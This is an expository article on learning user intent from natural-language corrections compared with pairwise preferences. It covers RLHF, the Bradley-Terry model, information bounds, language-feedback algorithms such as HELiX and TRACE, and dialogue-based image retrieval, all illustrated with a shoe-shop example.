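# Learning what users want from natural-language corrections rather than pairwise preferences

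## Corrections and comparisons as evidence of what a user wants

Programs that recommend products, move robots or write text do better when they learn what their users want. Users rarely state this fully, so the programs have to infer it from what users do and say. One common source of evidence is the pairwise preference, where the user picks the better of two outputs. Another is the natural-language correction, where the user says how an output should change.

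Suppose an online shop shows a brown boot to a shopper looking for boots. The shop could show a second boot beside it and ask the shopper to click on whichever is closer to what they have in mind, or it could show the brown boot alone and let the shopper type "like this but smaller". Both the click and the sentence are evidence of which boot the shopper wants, which the shop's software can't observe directly. They differ in how far they narrow the search and in how much the software has to assume to use them.

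### Intent as a hidden quantity

*Intent* is what the user wants. Researchers model it as a hidden quantity that the learner, the program receiving the feedback, has to estimate. In search, the natural choice is a hidden target item, such as the one boot in a catalogue that the user wants. A single target doesn't suit a robot carrying a cup or a language model writing a letter, because many outputs would do and some would be better than others. For those cases, researchers use a hidden *reward function*, which scores any output by how well it serves the user. The target item is a special case in which one boot gets a high score and every other boot gets a low one.

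People usually cannot write down their reward function. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a robot that should clean a table or scramble an egg. Its designer would have to express the goal in terms of the robot's sensors, and a simple formula that roughly captures the goal will often produce behaviour that satisfies the formula without doing what the person wants. People also leave much of what they want unsaid, as our shopper did by not typing that the boots should fit. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) counts both explicit instructions and implicit wishes, such as that the answer be true, as part of a user's intention.

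### What counts as a correction

A *comparison* is a judgment of which of two outputs is better, without a reason. A *correction* is a message in ordinary language in which the user says how one particular output should change. That output is the *reference item*, and the correction means little without it. For example, if a user is shown a brown boot and replies "smaller", the user means smaller than that boot.

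Several other kinds of feedback sit close by. Suppose someone asks a language model for a cover letter. The request is an instruction, because it comes before there is any output to talk about. Once a draft exists, "make the second paragraph shorter" is a correction. "The second paragraph wanders" is a *critique*, a written assessment of what is right or wrong in an output, which may or may not include a fix. If the person deletes two sentences, that is a direct edit, and if they give up on the draft and write the letter themselves, that is a demonstration. An edit or a demonstration supplies the learner with a finished example of something better. A correction supplies only a direction, and the learner has to construct or find the better output. The survey *Large Language Model Alignment with Complex Feedback* (2026) draws its line in much the same place, with edits and demonstrations on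 one side and comments such as "make the tone more formal" on the other. (Roboticists often use "correction" for a physical push on a robot's arm, which is a different signal.)

*Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (Jeon, Milli and Dragan, 2020) treats any piece of feedback, including a correction or a comparison, as a choice the person made from a set of options, and assumes that people tend to choose options that lead to higher reward. The learner then needs to know what the options were and what robot behaviour each one stands for. This is trivial for a comparison, because the options are the two outputs on the screen and each stands for itself. It is hard for language, because the options are all the things the person might have said, which nobody has listed, and a single phrase can stand for a whole range of behaviours.

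Jeon and colleagues warn that a learner may infer the wrong reward if it is wrong about the unstated set of options a person chose from. Suppose a shopper types "like this but smaller" into a search box. If they could just as well have typed "like this but cheaper", their choice is some evidence that size matters more to them than price. If they believe the search box only handles sizes and colours, the same request is not evidence of how much price matters to them.

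### How comparisons train a model

The best-known use of comparisons is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare pairs of outputs, and engineers fit a *reward model* to those judgments. The reward model, usually a neural network, approximates the hidden reward function. Engineers then train the *policy*, the model that produces the outputs, by trial and error to get high scores from the reward model.

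Christiano and colleagues showed in 2017 that learning from pairwise preferences could work at scale, on Atari games and simulated robots. Contractors watched pairs of one- to two-second clips and said which they preferred. As the policy improved, it produced new clips for them to compare, and the reward model was updated with their answers. About an hour of this feedback was enough to train a simulated robot to do a backflip, a behaviour nobody had a good formula for.

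Ouyang and colleagues applied this method to general-purpose language models. Forty contract labelers first wrote example answers, which the researchers used to fine-tune OpenAI's GPT-3. Labelers then ranked the model's answers to about 33,000 prompts, and the researchers trained the reward model on those rankings. In the final evaluation, labelers preferred the answers of a model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion. Ouyang and colleagues noted that the training mostly served the wishes of their labelers and researchers. Pooled comparisons are evidence about what a group wants, and a single user may want something else.

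According to the 2026 survey, most large-scale pipelines still rely mainly on pairwise preference labels. Lambert reports in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that many new teams now skip human labels and use judgments from other AI models or ready-made reward models instead.

### The Bradley-Terry model

To fit a reward model, engineers need a rule that connects hidden scores to visible choices. Nearly everyone uses the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952. If output A has reward $r_A$ and output B has reward $r_B$, the probability that the user prefers A is

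$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{e^{r_A}}{e^{r_A} + e^{r_B}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

If the small boot is worth 2 to the shopper and the large boot 1, the difference is 1 and the formula gives 1/(1 + e⁻¹), or about 0.73. The shopper should therefore pick the small boot roughly 73 times in 100. With a difference of 3, that rises to about 95. Values of 102 and 101 would give 73 again, because only the difference enters the formula. Christiano and colleagues compare this to Elo ratings in chess, where the difference between two players' ratings predicts how often one beats the other.

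Training applies the formula in reverse. The engineers know the choices and want the scores, so they adjust the reward model to make the observed choices as probable as possible. They do this by minimising the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to each choice. If the model scores the two boots in the wrong order, the shopper's actual choice gets a probability of 0.27 and the penalty is 1.31. Swapping the scores cuts the penalty to 0.31. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, describes this procedure as logistic regression, a routine statistical method, applied to reward differences.

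The formula assumes that people almost always choose correctly when the gap in reward is large, but people make mistakes even on easy questions. Christiano and colleagues allowed for this by assuming that the human answers at random 10% of the time, so that no choice is more than 95% predictable. The formula also assumes that every output has a single score. If someone prefers boot A to B, B to C and C to A, no set of scores can reproduce their preferences. *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar, 2026) proves that when real choices violate the model, the standard training objective targets the closest fit that the model allows, though that fit may still be poor.

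### Why a comparison yields at most one bit

A *bit* is the information that halves the number of equally likely possibilities. If the shop stocks 1,024 boots, each equally likely to be the target, singling one out takes ten bits, since ten halvings of 1,024 leave one. A comparison has only two possible answers, so it provides at most one bit on average, which it does when either answer would eliminate half the possibilities. If the learner can already predict the answer with 90% confidence, the expected gain falls to about 0.47 bits.

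Human inconsistency further reduces the information a comparison provides. *Asking Easy Questions* (2019), a paper on robots that choose which comparisons to ask for, defines the expected information as the learner's uncertainty about what the person will answer minus the person's own uncertainty when answering. Suppose the learner knows that one boot is better by one point of reward but has no idea which. The learner's uncertainty about the answer is then one bit. With a one-point gap, the shopper picks the better boot 73% of the time, which corresponds to 0.84 bits of uncertainty, so the comparison yields about 0.16 bits. Even when the gap is enormous, a comparison yields only about 0.71 bits if the shopper slips 5% of the time.

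Some interfaces let annotators give more than a choice between two responses. Lambert describes an eight-point scale for marking how much better one response is, which could carry up to three bits per answer. But the developers who collected those ratings reduced them to a two-way choice before training the reward model.

A learner can use a comparison to find out only about the ways the two options differ. Jeon and colleagues illustrate this with a robot crossing a room that has a rug in it. The person sees two paths, one over the rug and one around it, and picks the second. The learner can then rule out every reward function on which walking over the rug is good, but it learns nothing about whether the person cares about reaching the far side, because both paths end there. Whoever or whatever selects the pair therefore has to guess in advance which difference is worth asking about.

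When users give a correction, they choose what to comment on. Yang, Jun and colleagues (2024) make this their main argument for using language in *Trajectory Improvement and Reward Learning from Comparative Language Feedback*. A person who tells a robot to "move farther from the stove" has expressed a preference for a trajectory with more clearance over the one they saw. They also chose to mention distance rather than anything else, such as speed or height, so the distance to the stove is probably what most needs fixing.

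### Why comparisons came first

Comparisons are dominant despite carrying so little information, in large part because they are quick to collect. Christiano and colleagues' contractors took three to five seconds over an average question, so even the longest experiment needed only about five hours of human time. Judging is also easier than the alternatives. Pukdee and colleagues note that people find it far easier to state a preference than to assign calibrated scores, and Lambert notes that telling a good answer from a bad one is far easier than writing a good one. In robotics, the obvious alternative was demonstration. Bıyık (2022), in *Learning Preferences for Interactive Autonomy*, accepts that comparisons "contain very little information" next to demonstrations, but points out that people often demonstrate badly because a robot arm with many joints is hard to steer by remote control.

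Comparisons are also easy to pool. A thousand clicks from forty people all have the same form and go into the same sum when a probabilistic choice model is fitted to them. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives their fit with such models and their simplicity as two reasons why comparisons remain common. They also don't require the learner to understand language, which was decisive in 2017. A network trained from scratch on Atari frames could learn from which of two clips a person preferred, but it could not have used the sentence "stay closer to the left wall".

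Pretrained language models removed that obstacle. Yang and colleagues write that learning from verbal feedback is "doomed" without some prior knowledge of how words relate to the task, and that training a language encoder from scratch would take a prohibitive amount of data. They started from T5, an existing language model, and taught their system only how phrases correspond to robot movements. More recent systems accept free text directly. *LILO* (2025) uses a user's written remarks to search among options, and in its experiments one message could do better than as many as 8 to 16 comparisons.

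The 2026 survey analyzes HelpSteer3, a dataset in which several annotators chose between two answers, scored them and explained their choices in writing. It measures how well each kind of feedback predicted the majority's choice. An annotator's choice alone provided most of the information, and the written comments added only a little. This is partly a result of the set-up, since each annotator's choice is one of the votes that determine the majority. Written reasons helped more in predicting how strongly an annotator preferred the winner, adding about 0.9 bits of information beyond the choice alone. The survey concludes that the value of language depends on what one is trying to learn, which seems right. A choice may be nearly enough to rank two answers, but it is not enough to find out what to change.

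We need to know whether a correction gives a learner more information about intent than a comparison does, after accounting for the effort of writing it and the assumptions needed to interpret it. We also need to know how corrections fail. A shopper who asks for "smaller" boots might mean the shoe size or the heel, or might be wrong about their own feet. Someone else might not want boots and might send a correction only to change what the shop shows other people.

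## How much a correction can tell a learner in theory

Suppose a shop sells 64 shoes, one for each combination of four sizes, four colours and four styles. A shopper wants one of them, and the shop's software initially treats all 64 as equally likely. Identifying the right shoe takes six bits of information, because halving 64 six times leaves one. Each comparison between two shoes gives at most one bit, so software that relies on comparisons needs at least six on average, even if the shopper makes no mistakes and every pair splits the remaining shoes evenly.

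Now the software shows a brown boot in size 3, and the shopper replies "like this but smaller". If the reply is only about size, sizes 1 and 2 remain in every colour and style. That leaves 32 shoes, so the reply supplies one bit, the same as a perfect comparison. But "like this" may also mean that the colour and style are right. Then only the brown boot in sizes 1 and 2 remains, and the reply supplies five bits.

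Software that is unsure how to read a correction can divide its probability between the readings. For example, it might give the stricter reading a weight of 80% and spread the other 20% evenly over all 32 smaller shoes. Each of the two brown boots then has a probability of about 41%, and each of the other 30 shoes has about 0.6%. The remaining uncertainty is 2.4 bits, so the correction has provided about 3.6 bits.

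That figure is right only if shoppers mean the stricter reading 80% of the time. To see what happens otherwise, we can count how many times the message doubles the probability of the shoe the shopper wants. A negative number means the probability fell.

| How the software reads the message | If the shopper meant only the size | If the colour and style were also right |
|---|---|---|
| Size only | +1 bit | +1 bit |
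| 80% on the stricter reading | −0.9 bits on average | +4.7 bits |
| Stricter reading only | Rules out the right shoe 15 times in 16 | +5 bits |

Four of the five bits therefore depend on an assumption about how the shopper talks. The hedged reading does better on average than the cautious one if more than about a third of shoppers mean the stricter reading. If fewer do, ignoring the words "like this" works better. Full confidence in the stricter reading is the riskiest policy, because once the software assigns the right shoe a probability of zero, no later message can raise it.

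A choice among more than two options can also yield more than one bit. If the shop displays eight shoes and asks which is closest to what the customer wants, a click can yield up to three bits, and the software doesn't have to interpret any language. That is more than the cautious reading of "smaller" yields and a little less than the hedged reading does.

The same limit applies to sentences. An answer drawn from eight possibilities can carry at most three bits on average, whether the possibilities are pictures or phrases. How much a correction tells the learner depends on what else the shopper could have said. "Like this but smaller" can carry five bits only if the shopper would have said it for just two of the 64 shoes and something else for the other 62.

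### What the user could have said instead

Reward-rational choice, the framework in which every piece of feedback is a choice from a set of options, turns this dependence into a formula. Jeon and colleagues write the probability that a person with reward function $r$ chooses option $c$ from the set $C$ as

$$P(c \mid r) = \frac{e^{\beta\, r(\psi(c))}}{\sum_{c' \in C} e^{\beta\, r(\psi(c'))}}$$

The *grounding function* $\psi$ maps an option to the output it stands for. If a phrase stands for many outputs, the formula uses their average reward. $\beta$ describes how reliably the person picks the best option. They choose at random when it is zero and almost always choose the best option when it is high. With two outputs to choose from and $\beta$ set to 1, the formula is the Bradley-Terry model. The learner applies Bayes' rule to the formula, raising the probability of reward functions that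 make the person's choice likely.

In the shoe shop, "smaller" describes 32 shoes, and "smaller, and in black" describes eight. If the shopper wants a small black boot, a random pick has a 1 in 32 chance of being right after the first phrase and a 1 in 8 chance after the second. A shopper who chooses words well will therefore mention black. If they don't, they probably don't want black, and the same goes for every other colour and style they could have named. This reasoning leads to the five-bit reading for a shopper who names only what should change and always picks the most useful phrase.

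The same correction about the same shoes can support the opposite conclusion if the software uses a different list of phrases the shopper could have typed. If shoppers can just as easily type "exactly the same but smaller", those who want the brown boot will type that, so a plain "smaller" becomes evidence against the brown boot.

Jeon and colleagues illustrate this kind of reasoning with the instruction "Do not go into the water". A robot that stands still obeys it perfectly. But a person who wanted the robot to stand still would have said so, so the robot should conclude that the person wants it to go somewhere. This reasoning makes their treatment of language equivalent to the rational speech acts model, a standard account of how listeners work out what speakers mean.

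The choice of model also determines how much a learner gets from someone who changes a robot's path by hand. An engineer can record the change as a comparison in which the new path beats the old one, or treat it as a choice from all the changes the person could have made. In the example of the robot and the rug, the comparison showed only that the person wants the robot to keep off the rug. Modelling the push as a choice among all possible pushes also rules out reward functions that favour dirtying the rug, because the person could have chosen a path that grazed its edge and did not. Similarly, a shop that records "like this but smaller" as "size 2 beats size 3" keeps only the first bit of information from the correction.

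The kind of feedback a person chooses to give is also evidence of what they want. Jeon and colleagues simulated a person supervising an agent that had to reach a goal on a grid with lava. The person could nudge the agent's path or switch the agent off. When every available nudge led through lava, the person switched the agent off. A learner that took the rejected nudges into account became more confident that lava was bad than one that used only the decision to switch the agent off.

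The gain depended on the person choosing the type of feedback deliberately. When the simulated person chose at random, a learner that treated the choice as informative formed badly wrong beliefs and behaved worse. When the person was at least moderately deliberate, it made little difference whether the learner knew exactly how deliberate they were. A real shopper may click on a picture because typing is a nuisance, and software that infers something about shoes from the choice to click would be making the same mistake.

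The best kind of feedback also changes as the learner's knowledge grows. In another simulation, Jeon and colleagues let a learner ask for either demonstrations or comparisons on grids of 25 by 25 squares. Demonstrations narrowed the possibilities fastest at the start, and comparisons were better for fine-tuning at the end. They didn't test verbal corrections, but the shoe shop example suggests a similar order. "Like this but smaller" can narrow 64 shoes to two. After that, it's quickest to let the shopper choose between the two boots.

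### Learning from messages without a list of alternatives

*Formalizing Learning from Language Feedback with Provable Guarantees* (Xu, Nie and colleagues, 2026) assumes only that the learner can tell whether a message is consistent with a guess about what the user wants. The learner doesn't need a list of what the user might have said.

In their set-up, the learner repeatedly takes an action, such as recommending a film, and receives a message about it. The action also earns a reward between 0 and 1, which the learner never sees. The learner's *regret* is the total reward it loses by not taking the best action every time.

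A *hypothesis* is a text that describes the task in enough detail to determine how good each action is and what feedback it would receive. For film recommendations, it might describe a user who likes fantasy films from this century. A *verifier* compares a hypothesis with a message and returns zero if they are consistent, or a penalty of up to one if they aren't. It can reject a hypothesis but can't confirm one. Xu and colleagues give the example of a coin that lands heads with probability 0, 0.1 or 0.5. If the learner bets on heads and hears "match", the verifier rejects 0, because a coin with that probability never lands heads, and keeps the other two values.

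Their guarantees need three assumptions:

- The true hypothesis is among the candidates, and the learner can work out from any hypothesis how much reward each action would earn.
- The learner has a verifier.
- The feedback is *unbiased*, which means that no hypothesis gets a lower average penalty than the true one.

How fast such a learner can improve depends on a quantity that Xu and colleagues call the *transfer eluder dimension*. This is the length of the longest list of actions in which, for each new action, there are two hypotheses that agree closely on the feedback for every earlier action but disagree about the new action's reward. Informative feedback soon eliminates such pairs of hypotheses, which keeps the list short.

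The formal definition fixes a tolerance $\epsilon$. Let $r_\eta(a)$ be the reward of action $a$ under hypothesis $\eta$, let $f_{\eta'}(a)$ be the distribution of messages that $a$ attracts if $\eta'$ is true, and let $\ell(a,o,\eta)$ be the verifier's penalty for $\eta$ after message $o$. Action $a$ *depends* on the earlier actions $a_1,\dots,a_n$ if every pair of hypotheses that satisfies

$$\sum_{i=1}^{n}\Big(\mathbb{E}_{o\sim f_{\eta'}(a_i)}[\ell(a_i,o,\eta)]-\ell^{\min}_{\eta'}(a_i)\Big)\le\epsilon^2$$

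also satisfies $|r_\eta(a)-r_{\eta'}(a)|\le\epsilon$. Here $\ell^{\min}_{\eta'}(a_i)$ is the lowest average penalty that any hypothesis could get, so the sum measures how badly $\eta$ explains the messages that $\eta'$ would produce. The dimension is the length of the longest sequence in which, for some tolerance of at least $\epsilon$, no action depends on the ones before it. The ordinary eluder dimension, which Russo and Van Roy introduced in 2013 for learning from rewards, has squared differences in reward where this definition has penalties.

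Xu and colleagues then build an algorithm, HELiX, whose regret they can bound using the dimension. It works as follows:

1. Start with every hypothesis and take a random action.
2. Read the feedback, and drop any hypothesis whose average penalty so far exceeds the lowest one by more than a set margin.
3. If some action is best under every remaining hypothesis, take it.
4. Otherwise, find the highest reward that any remaining hypothesis predicts for any action, and take that action. Then return to step 2.

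Step 4 is a standard way to explore. If the optimistic prediction is right, the learner earns a high reward, and if it is wrong, informative feedback provides evidence against the hypothesis that produced it.

Ignoring logarithmic factors, the regret after $T$ rounds grows no faster than $T^{3/4}$ times the square root of the dimension. Running 16 times as many rounds therefore multiplies the bound on total regret by eight and halves the bound on average regret per round.

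### A lock with five digits

Xu and colleagues calculate the dimension for a learner that has to find a hidden sequence of correct reasoning steps. This problem has the same structure as finding the code to a combination lock, where five digits with ten options each give 100,000 possible codes. The dimension depends heavily on the kind of feedback the learner gets.

| Feedback | For the lock | Dimension, with $L$ steps and $S$ options each | With 5 steps and 10 options |
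|---|---|---|---|
| Whether all steps are correct | "Wrong" | $S^L$ | 100,000 |
| Where the first mistake is | "The third digit is wrong" | $S \times L$ | 50 |
| How to correct the first mistake | "The third digit should be 7" | $L$ | 5 |
| All the correct steps | "The code is 41729" | 1 | 1 |

The numbers are orders of magnitude and upper limits. A learner that hears only "wrong" has to try codes one at a time. If it also learns where the first mistake is, it can work out the digits in order, with up to ten tries for each, and a correction saves it those tries.

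A correction such as "the third digit should be 7" is worth ten times as much here as a critique such as "the third digit is wrong", because each digit has ten options. The advantage shrinks with fewer options. Xu and colleagues also consider a string of zeros and ones, with feedback that marks every digit as right or wrong. The dimension is then 1, because marking a digit as wrong also reveals the correct one.

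### What the result leaves open

The exponential advantage in the table is over a scalar reward, a single number for each attempt. In this example the number is almost always zero, so the learner can predict the answer "wrong" with near certainty and gains less than a thousandth of a bit from hearing it. Comparisons could do much better. The code contains 16.6 bits, so a learner with ideal comparisons could find it in about 17, compared with five corrections. That is a difference of a factor of three or four, whereas corrections and the all-or-nothing reward differ by a factor of 20,000. Seventeen comparisons is the best case, since it requires a user who can always say which of two wrong codes is closer, which the user can't judge from an all-or-nothing reward.

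Xu and colleagues also prove that learning from feedback is no harder than learning from reward, but only if the feedback is *discriminative*. Feedback is discriminative if, whenever two hypotheses assign different rewards to an action, the feedback on that action helps to tell them apart. They classify pairwise comparisons as non-discriminative. A learner that is told that one boot is better than another still doesn't know how good either is. The theorem therefore doesn't show whether a learner can learn more from corrections or from comparisons.

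Whether "like this but smaller" is discriminative depends on the model of the shopper's intent. If the shopper wants exactly one shoe, any correction reveals that the shoe on display isn't the one, and there is nothing more to learn about that shoe's reward. If the shopper likes some shoes more than others, "smaller" doesn't reveal whether the displayed shoe was nearly right or far from it, so the guarantee covers only the first case.

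The assumption of unbiased feedback is also hard to meet. A verifier may misjudge individual messages, but only if its errors cancel out. A fixed error adds a term to the regret bound that grows with every round, in proportion to the square root of the error, so more feedback doesn't remove it. Software that always takes "like this" in the strict sense, when shoppers mean only the size, has this kind of bias. A user who lies also violates the assumption.

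Although a small dimension is a good sign, a large one does not prove that a problem is hard. Suppose the feedback names the best action but reveals nothing about the rewards of the others. The dimension can then be infinite, because the learner never finds out those rewards, yet HELiX solves the problem in one step. Xu and colleagues acknowledge this and leave a true lower bound as an open question.

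The experiments show that a language model can run an approximate version of the algorithm. Xu and colleagues had Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model, play Battleship and Minesweeper with at most 20 moves per game. At each move, the model proposed several hypotheses with an action for each, then scored every action under every hypothesis. This earned more reward than having the model reason to a single hypothesis and act on it, but used about four times as many tokens. When the researchers checked ten Battleship games by hand, the true hypothesis was among the model's candidates at about 96% of the steps. The feedback was hits, misses and partly revealed maps, all generated by the rules of the game, so the results provide little evidence of how well the method would handle a shopper's loose wording.

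### Testing a reading before relying on it

The shoe shop can check what "like this" means instead of guessing. This is the main idea of *Constraint Tree Exploration for Learning from Language Feedback* (Li, Jiang and Li, 2026), which models intent as a set of hidden requirements and treats a complaint as evidence that the output violated one of them. Its algorithm, TRACE, keeps a list of the requirements it has accepted. To test a candidate requirement, TRACE shows the user several outputs that satisfy both the candidate and everything on the list. If a reply contradicts any of these requirements, TRACE rejects the candidate. If no reply does so over a fixed number of outputs, TRACE adds the candidate to the list.

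In the shoe shop, the software might accept "smaller than size 3" and then test "brown" by showing small brown shoes. If the shopper answers "I wanted black", the software drops brown after only one wasted round and learns to test black next. Li and colleagues distinguish these two uses of a message. *Falsification* checks whether the message contradicts the requirements under test, and *identification* extracts the name of a requirement that the output violated. If the software is testing "from the 1980s" and shows a film from that decade, the reply "I wanted something from the 90s" serves both uses, while "I wanted a comedy" supplies a new candidate without contradicting the decade. TRACE tests named requirements first, but they still have to pass the test.

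The number of tests grows roughly with $H$, the number of candidate requirements, if messages don't name a missing requirement, and roughly with $K/p$ if they do. Here $K$ is the number of true requirements and $p$ is the chance that the software extracts a missing one from an informative message. If there are thousands of candidates and only three true requirements, names should greatly reduce the number of tests.

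The constants in the proof are large, though. With 60 candidates, three true requirements and a permitted failure rate of 5%, the formula for blind search gives 288 tests. The formula for named requirements gives 473, even if the software never misses a name. Under these formulas, naming requirements takes fewer tests only once there are around 100 candidates.

In practice, names helped much sooner. Li and colleagues ran TRACE on a version of the code-breaking game Mastermind with 60 candidates. With names, its average number of tests fell from 51 to 18 and its success rate rose from 74% to 99%.

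They also tested TRACE on film recommendation, with a limit on how many recommendation lists each method could try. TRACE succeeded in 73% of runs with a limit of 20 and in 86% with a limit of 60. A small language model given the same information in its prompt succeeded in at most 42% and 48%, depending on the prompting method.

Another experiment is more relevant to misread corrections. Li and colleagues replaced some of the extracted requirements with wrong ones, such as the wrong decade, and compared TRACE with methods that accepted every requirement at once.

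| Share of extracted requirements that were wrong | TRACE | Best method that accepted them at once |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 90% | 23% |
| 20% | 74% | 16% |
| 50% | 60% | 8% |

This robustness depends on detecting contradictions. The wrong requirements affected only what TRACE tested next, while simple rules still detected contradictions reliably. When Li and colleagues replaced those rules with a language model in a separate trial of the version without names, the share of runs that ever found an acceptable list fell from 57% to 21%. Testing also uses up the user's patience, since each test shows another full recommendation. With one recommendation per test instead of the usual five, TRACE still reached 65% success, after an average of about four and a half rounds of feedback.

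The guarantee for named requirements applies only when every wrong candidate is incompatible with what the user wants, as the wrong decade is for someone who wants a film from the 1990s. Many wrong guesses about shoes are compatible with the right answer. A shopper may not care about leather and still want a boot that happens to be leather. The software could then accept "leather" as a requirement, because no reply would contradict it. This wouldn't rule out the boot, but it would waste tests.

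### What comparison data can recover

Comparisons don't depend on how a shopper phrases things, but they also have limits. Even with unlimited comparisons, a shop would learn only how often shoppers prefer each shoe to each of the others it was paired with. Pukdee and colleagues treat these frequencies as the basic information in comparison data and work out when a single set of scores can reproduce them.

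One sufficient condition is that, for a given request, the winning and losing outputs are statistically independent, as if drawn from separate pools. An output's score is then the natural logarithm of its frequency among winners divided by its frequency among losers. If one boot appears three times as often among winners as among losers, and another appears equally often in both groups, their scores are about 1.1 and 0. The Bradley-Terry model then predicts that shoppers will prefer the first boot to the second 75% of the time.

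If no set of scores fits the choices, more data doesn't solve the problem. Pukdee and colleagues simulated choices that violated the model and trained on up to 131,072 comparisons. The predicted probabilities were still off by an average of 6.6 percentage points, compared with 2.8 when the choices followed the model.

Even when scores fit, the number of comparisons a learner needs depends on *margin* and *connectivity*. Margin is the gap in score between outputs, which matters because a small error can reverse a close pair. Connectivity is how well the comparisons link the outputs that the learner will later have to rank. If a shop compares boots only with boots and sandals only with sandals, no number of clicks will show whether the shopper prefers boots to sandals.

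Margins and connectivity both affect accuracy on real datasets. Pukdee and colleagues trained reward models on 10,000 pairs from each of four public datasets and tested them on answers to general-purpose requests. Training on HH-RLHF, which emphasises safety, gave 74% accuracy. Training on SHP gave 78% despite smaller margins, because its comparisons were much better connected to the test answers. Training on UltraFeedback, which also supplied the test answers, gave the highest accuracy, 82%. Its connectivity was lower than SHP's, but its margins were larger.

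This analysis also applies to a common use of corrections, in which engineers revise an output as the user asked and record the new version as the winner over the old one. Pukdee and colleagues warn that when the winner is an edited copy of the loser, the two are not independent, and the Bradley-Terry model may not suit the data. Dependent pairs can still happen to fit the model. Connectivity is also a concern, because if every pair consists of a boot and a slightly smaller copy, the data may show very clearly that shoppers want smaller boots but contain nothing about colour or style.

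## Finding an image by saying how it should differ

Since the 1990s, researchers have built image search systems that learn from users' reactions. In early systems, the user marked each result as relevant or irrelevant. Marking a picture of a boot as irrelevant can rule it out, but doesn't show what is wrong with the boot.

WhittleSearch, which Adriana Kovashka, Devi Parikh and Kristen Grauman introduced in 2012, let users give a reason using a fixed vocabulary of *relative attributes*. A user could ask for shoes that were "shinier than these" or "more formal than these". The system scored every shoe on ten attributes, and each request narrowed the search to shoes with higher or lower scores than the displayed one. If the displayed shoe is in the middle of the ranking, "shinier" removes half the catalogue, which provides one bit of information. Users could also comment on several attributes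 at once.

A fixed vocabulary gives the software a complete list of the requests a user could have made, which helps it interpret the one they chose. But someone who wants leopard print on the straps has no way to ask for it.

### A dialogue in free language

Guo, Rennie and colleagues (2018), in *Dialog-based Interactive Image Retrieval*, let users type whatever they liked. Their system helps a shopper find one particular shoe. At each turn it displays a shoe, and the shopper types how the shoe they want differs from it. The system has three parts:

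1. The *response encoder* converts the displayed photo and the comment into two lists of numbers and merges them into one.
2. The *state tracker* combines the result with a memory of earlier turns. If the shopper has already asked for black, a request for a higher heel should lead to black shoes with higher heels. The tracker is a gated recurrent unit, a small network that learns what to keep from earlier steps and what to overwrite.
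3. The *candidate generator* treats the tracker's output as a point in the same space as the catalogue photos. It displays the shoe whose photo is nearest to that point.

During training, the generator also tries other nearby shoes. It picks shoe $j$ from the $K$ nearest with probability

$$\pi(j) = \frac{e^{-d_j}}{\sum_{k=1}^{K} e^{-d_k}}$$

where $d_j$ is the distance to that shoe's photo. A shoe at distance 1 is therefore about 2.7 times as likely to appear as a shoe at distance 2.

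### Training against a simulated shopper

Guo and colleagues wanted the target shoe to rank as high as possible in the catalogue. They measured this by its *rank percentile*, roughly the share of the catalogue that ranks below it. Networks are usually trained by following smooth changes in a score, which doesn't work directly on a rank because it changes in jumps. They used reinforcement learning instead, with the percentile after each turn as the reward.

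Reinforcement learning needs far more dialogues than the researchers could practically collect from people, so they built a simulated shopper. To build it, they hired workers through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks. Each worker looked at two shoes, played a customer who wanted one of them, and completed a sentence that began "Unlike the provided image, the ones I want". The workers wrote 10,751 comments. Most were four to eight words long, and most combined several points, often about the position or structure of a detail.

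When the two shoes were very different, workers often described the one they wanted instead of comparing them. Guo and colleagues therefore collected direct descriptions of 3,600 shoes and paired each with photos of dissimilar ones. They trained an image-captioning network to write a comment for any pair of shoes. The network takes only the displayed shoe and the target as input, so the simulated shopper never refers back to a shoe from an earlier turn.

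Training the search system took two stages. The first used a *triplet loss*, which penalises the tracker if its output $s_t$ isn't closer to the target photo $x^+$ than to a random photo $x^-$ by at least a margin $m$:

$$\max\big(0,\ \lVert s_t - x^+\rVert - \lVert s_t - x^-\rVert + m\big)$$

In the second stage, the system simulated the rest of the dialogue for different shoes it could display next, added up the rewards for each, and learned to display the shoe with the highest total. This can favour a shoe that is unlikely to be the target but likely to draw a useful comment.

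### What free language added

Guo and colleagues tested the system on 4,658 shoes held out of training. After two turns with the simulated shopper, the target shoe reached an average percentile of 98, so about 90 shoes still ranked above it.

To find out how much free language contributed, they trained the same kind of system on simulated attribute comments such as "more shiny". The comments covered one, three or all ten attributes per turn, with three matching the length of a typical free comment. Free language led to higher percentiles than any of these. Using a deep network to score the attributes narrowed the gap but didn't close it. The vocabulary therefore seems to have been the main limit, since a comment on all ten attributes covers everything the fixed list can express.

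The researchers also collected 50 five-turn dialogues between real people and each of two systems, their own and WhittleSearch. The target shoe's average percentile rank was 89.9 with free language and 70.3 with WhittleSearch, which means that about 470 and 1,380 of the catalogue's 4,658 shoes, respectively, ranked above it. People often began with the colour and type of shoe and moved on to details such as "thinner" or "higher heel". They reported that typing felt more natural than choosing attributes from a list.

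Free language probably doesn't account for the whole gap of nearly 20 points, because Guo and colleagues' system also used newer methods for representing images. The simulated test controls for this better, but it favored the system, which had trained with the same simulated shopper. The system did clearly worse with real people, even though they had five turns. The results show that people's own words work better than a list of ten attributes, but not that they work better than pairwise comparisons, which neither experiment included.

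### Composed image retrieval

Much of the later research studies a single turn of such a dialogue, known as *composed image retrieval*. The query is a reference image plus a *modification text*, a correction such as "make it more formal". The system must find the target image in a large collection. Current systems start from pretrained models that connect pictures with words, and differ in how they combine the two parts of the query.

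Zheng, Ahn and colleagues (2026), in *Less is More*, turn the query into a description of the target. A vision-language model, GPT-5.1 in their experiments, reads the reference image and the modification text and writes a short caption for the image the user wants. CLIP, a network that maps pictures and sentences into the same space, measures how similar this caption is to each image $I$ in the collection. The system then adds a smaller term for similarity to the reference image:

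$$S(I) = S_{\text{caption}}(I) + \alpha\, S_{\text{reference}}(I)$$

The weight $\alpha$ is 0.2 for general photos and 0.3 for clothes. A second vision-language model gives each of the 20 best results two scores out of ten, one for making the requested change and one for preserving everything else. The final ranking of these 20 weights the change score at 70% and the preservation score at 30%.

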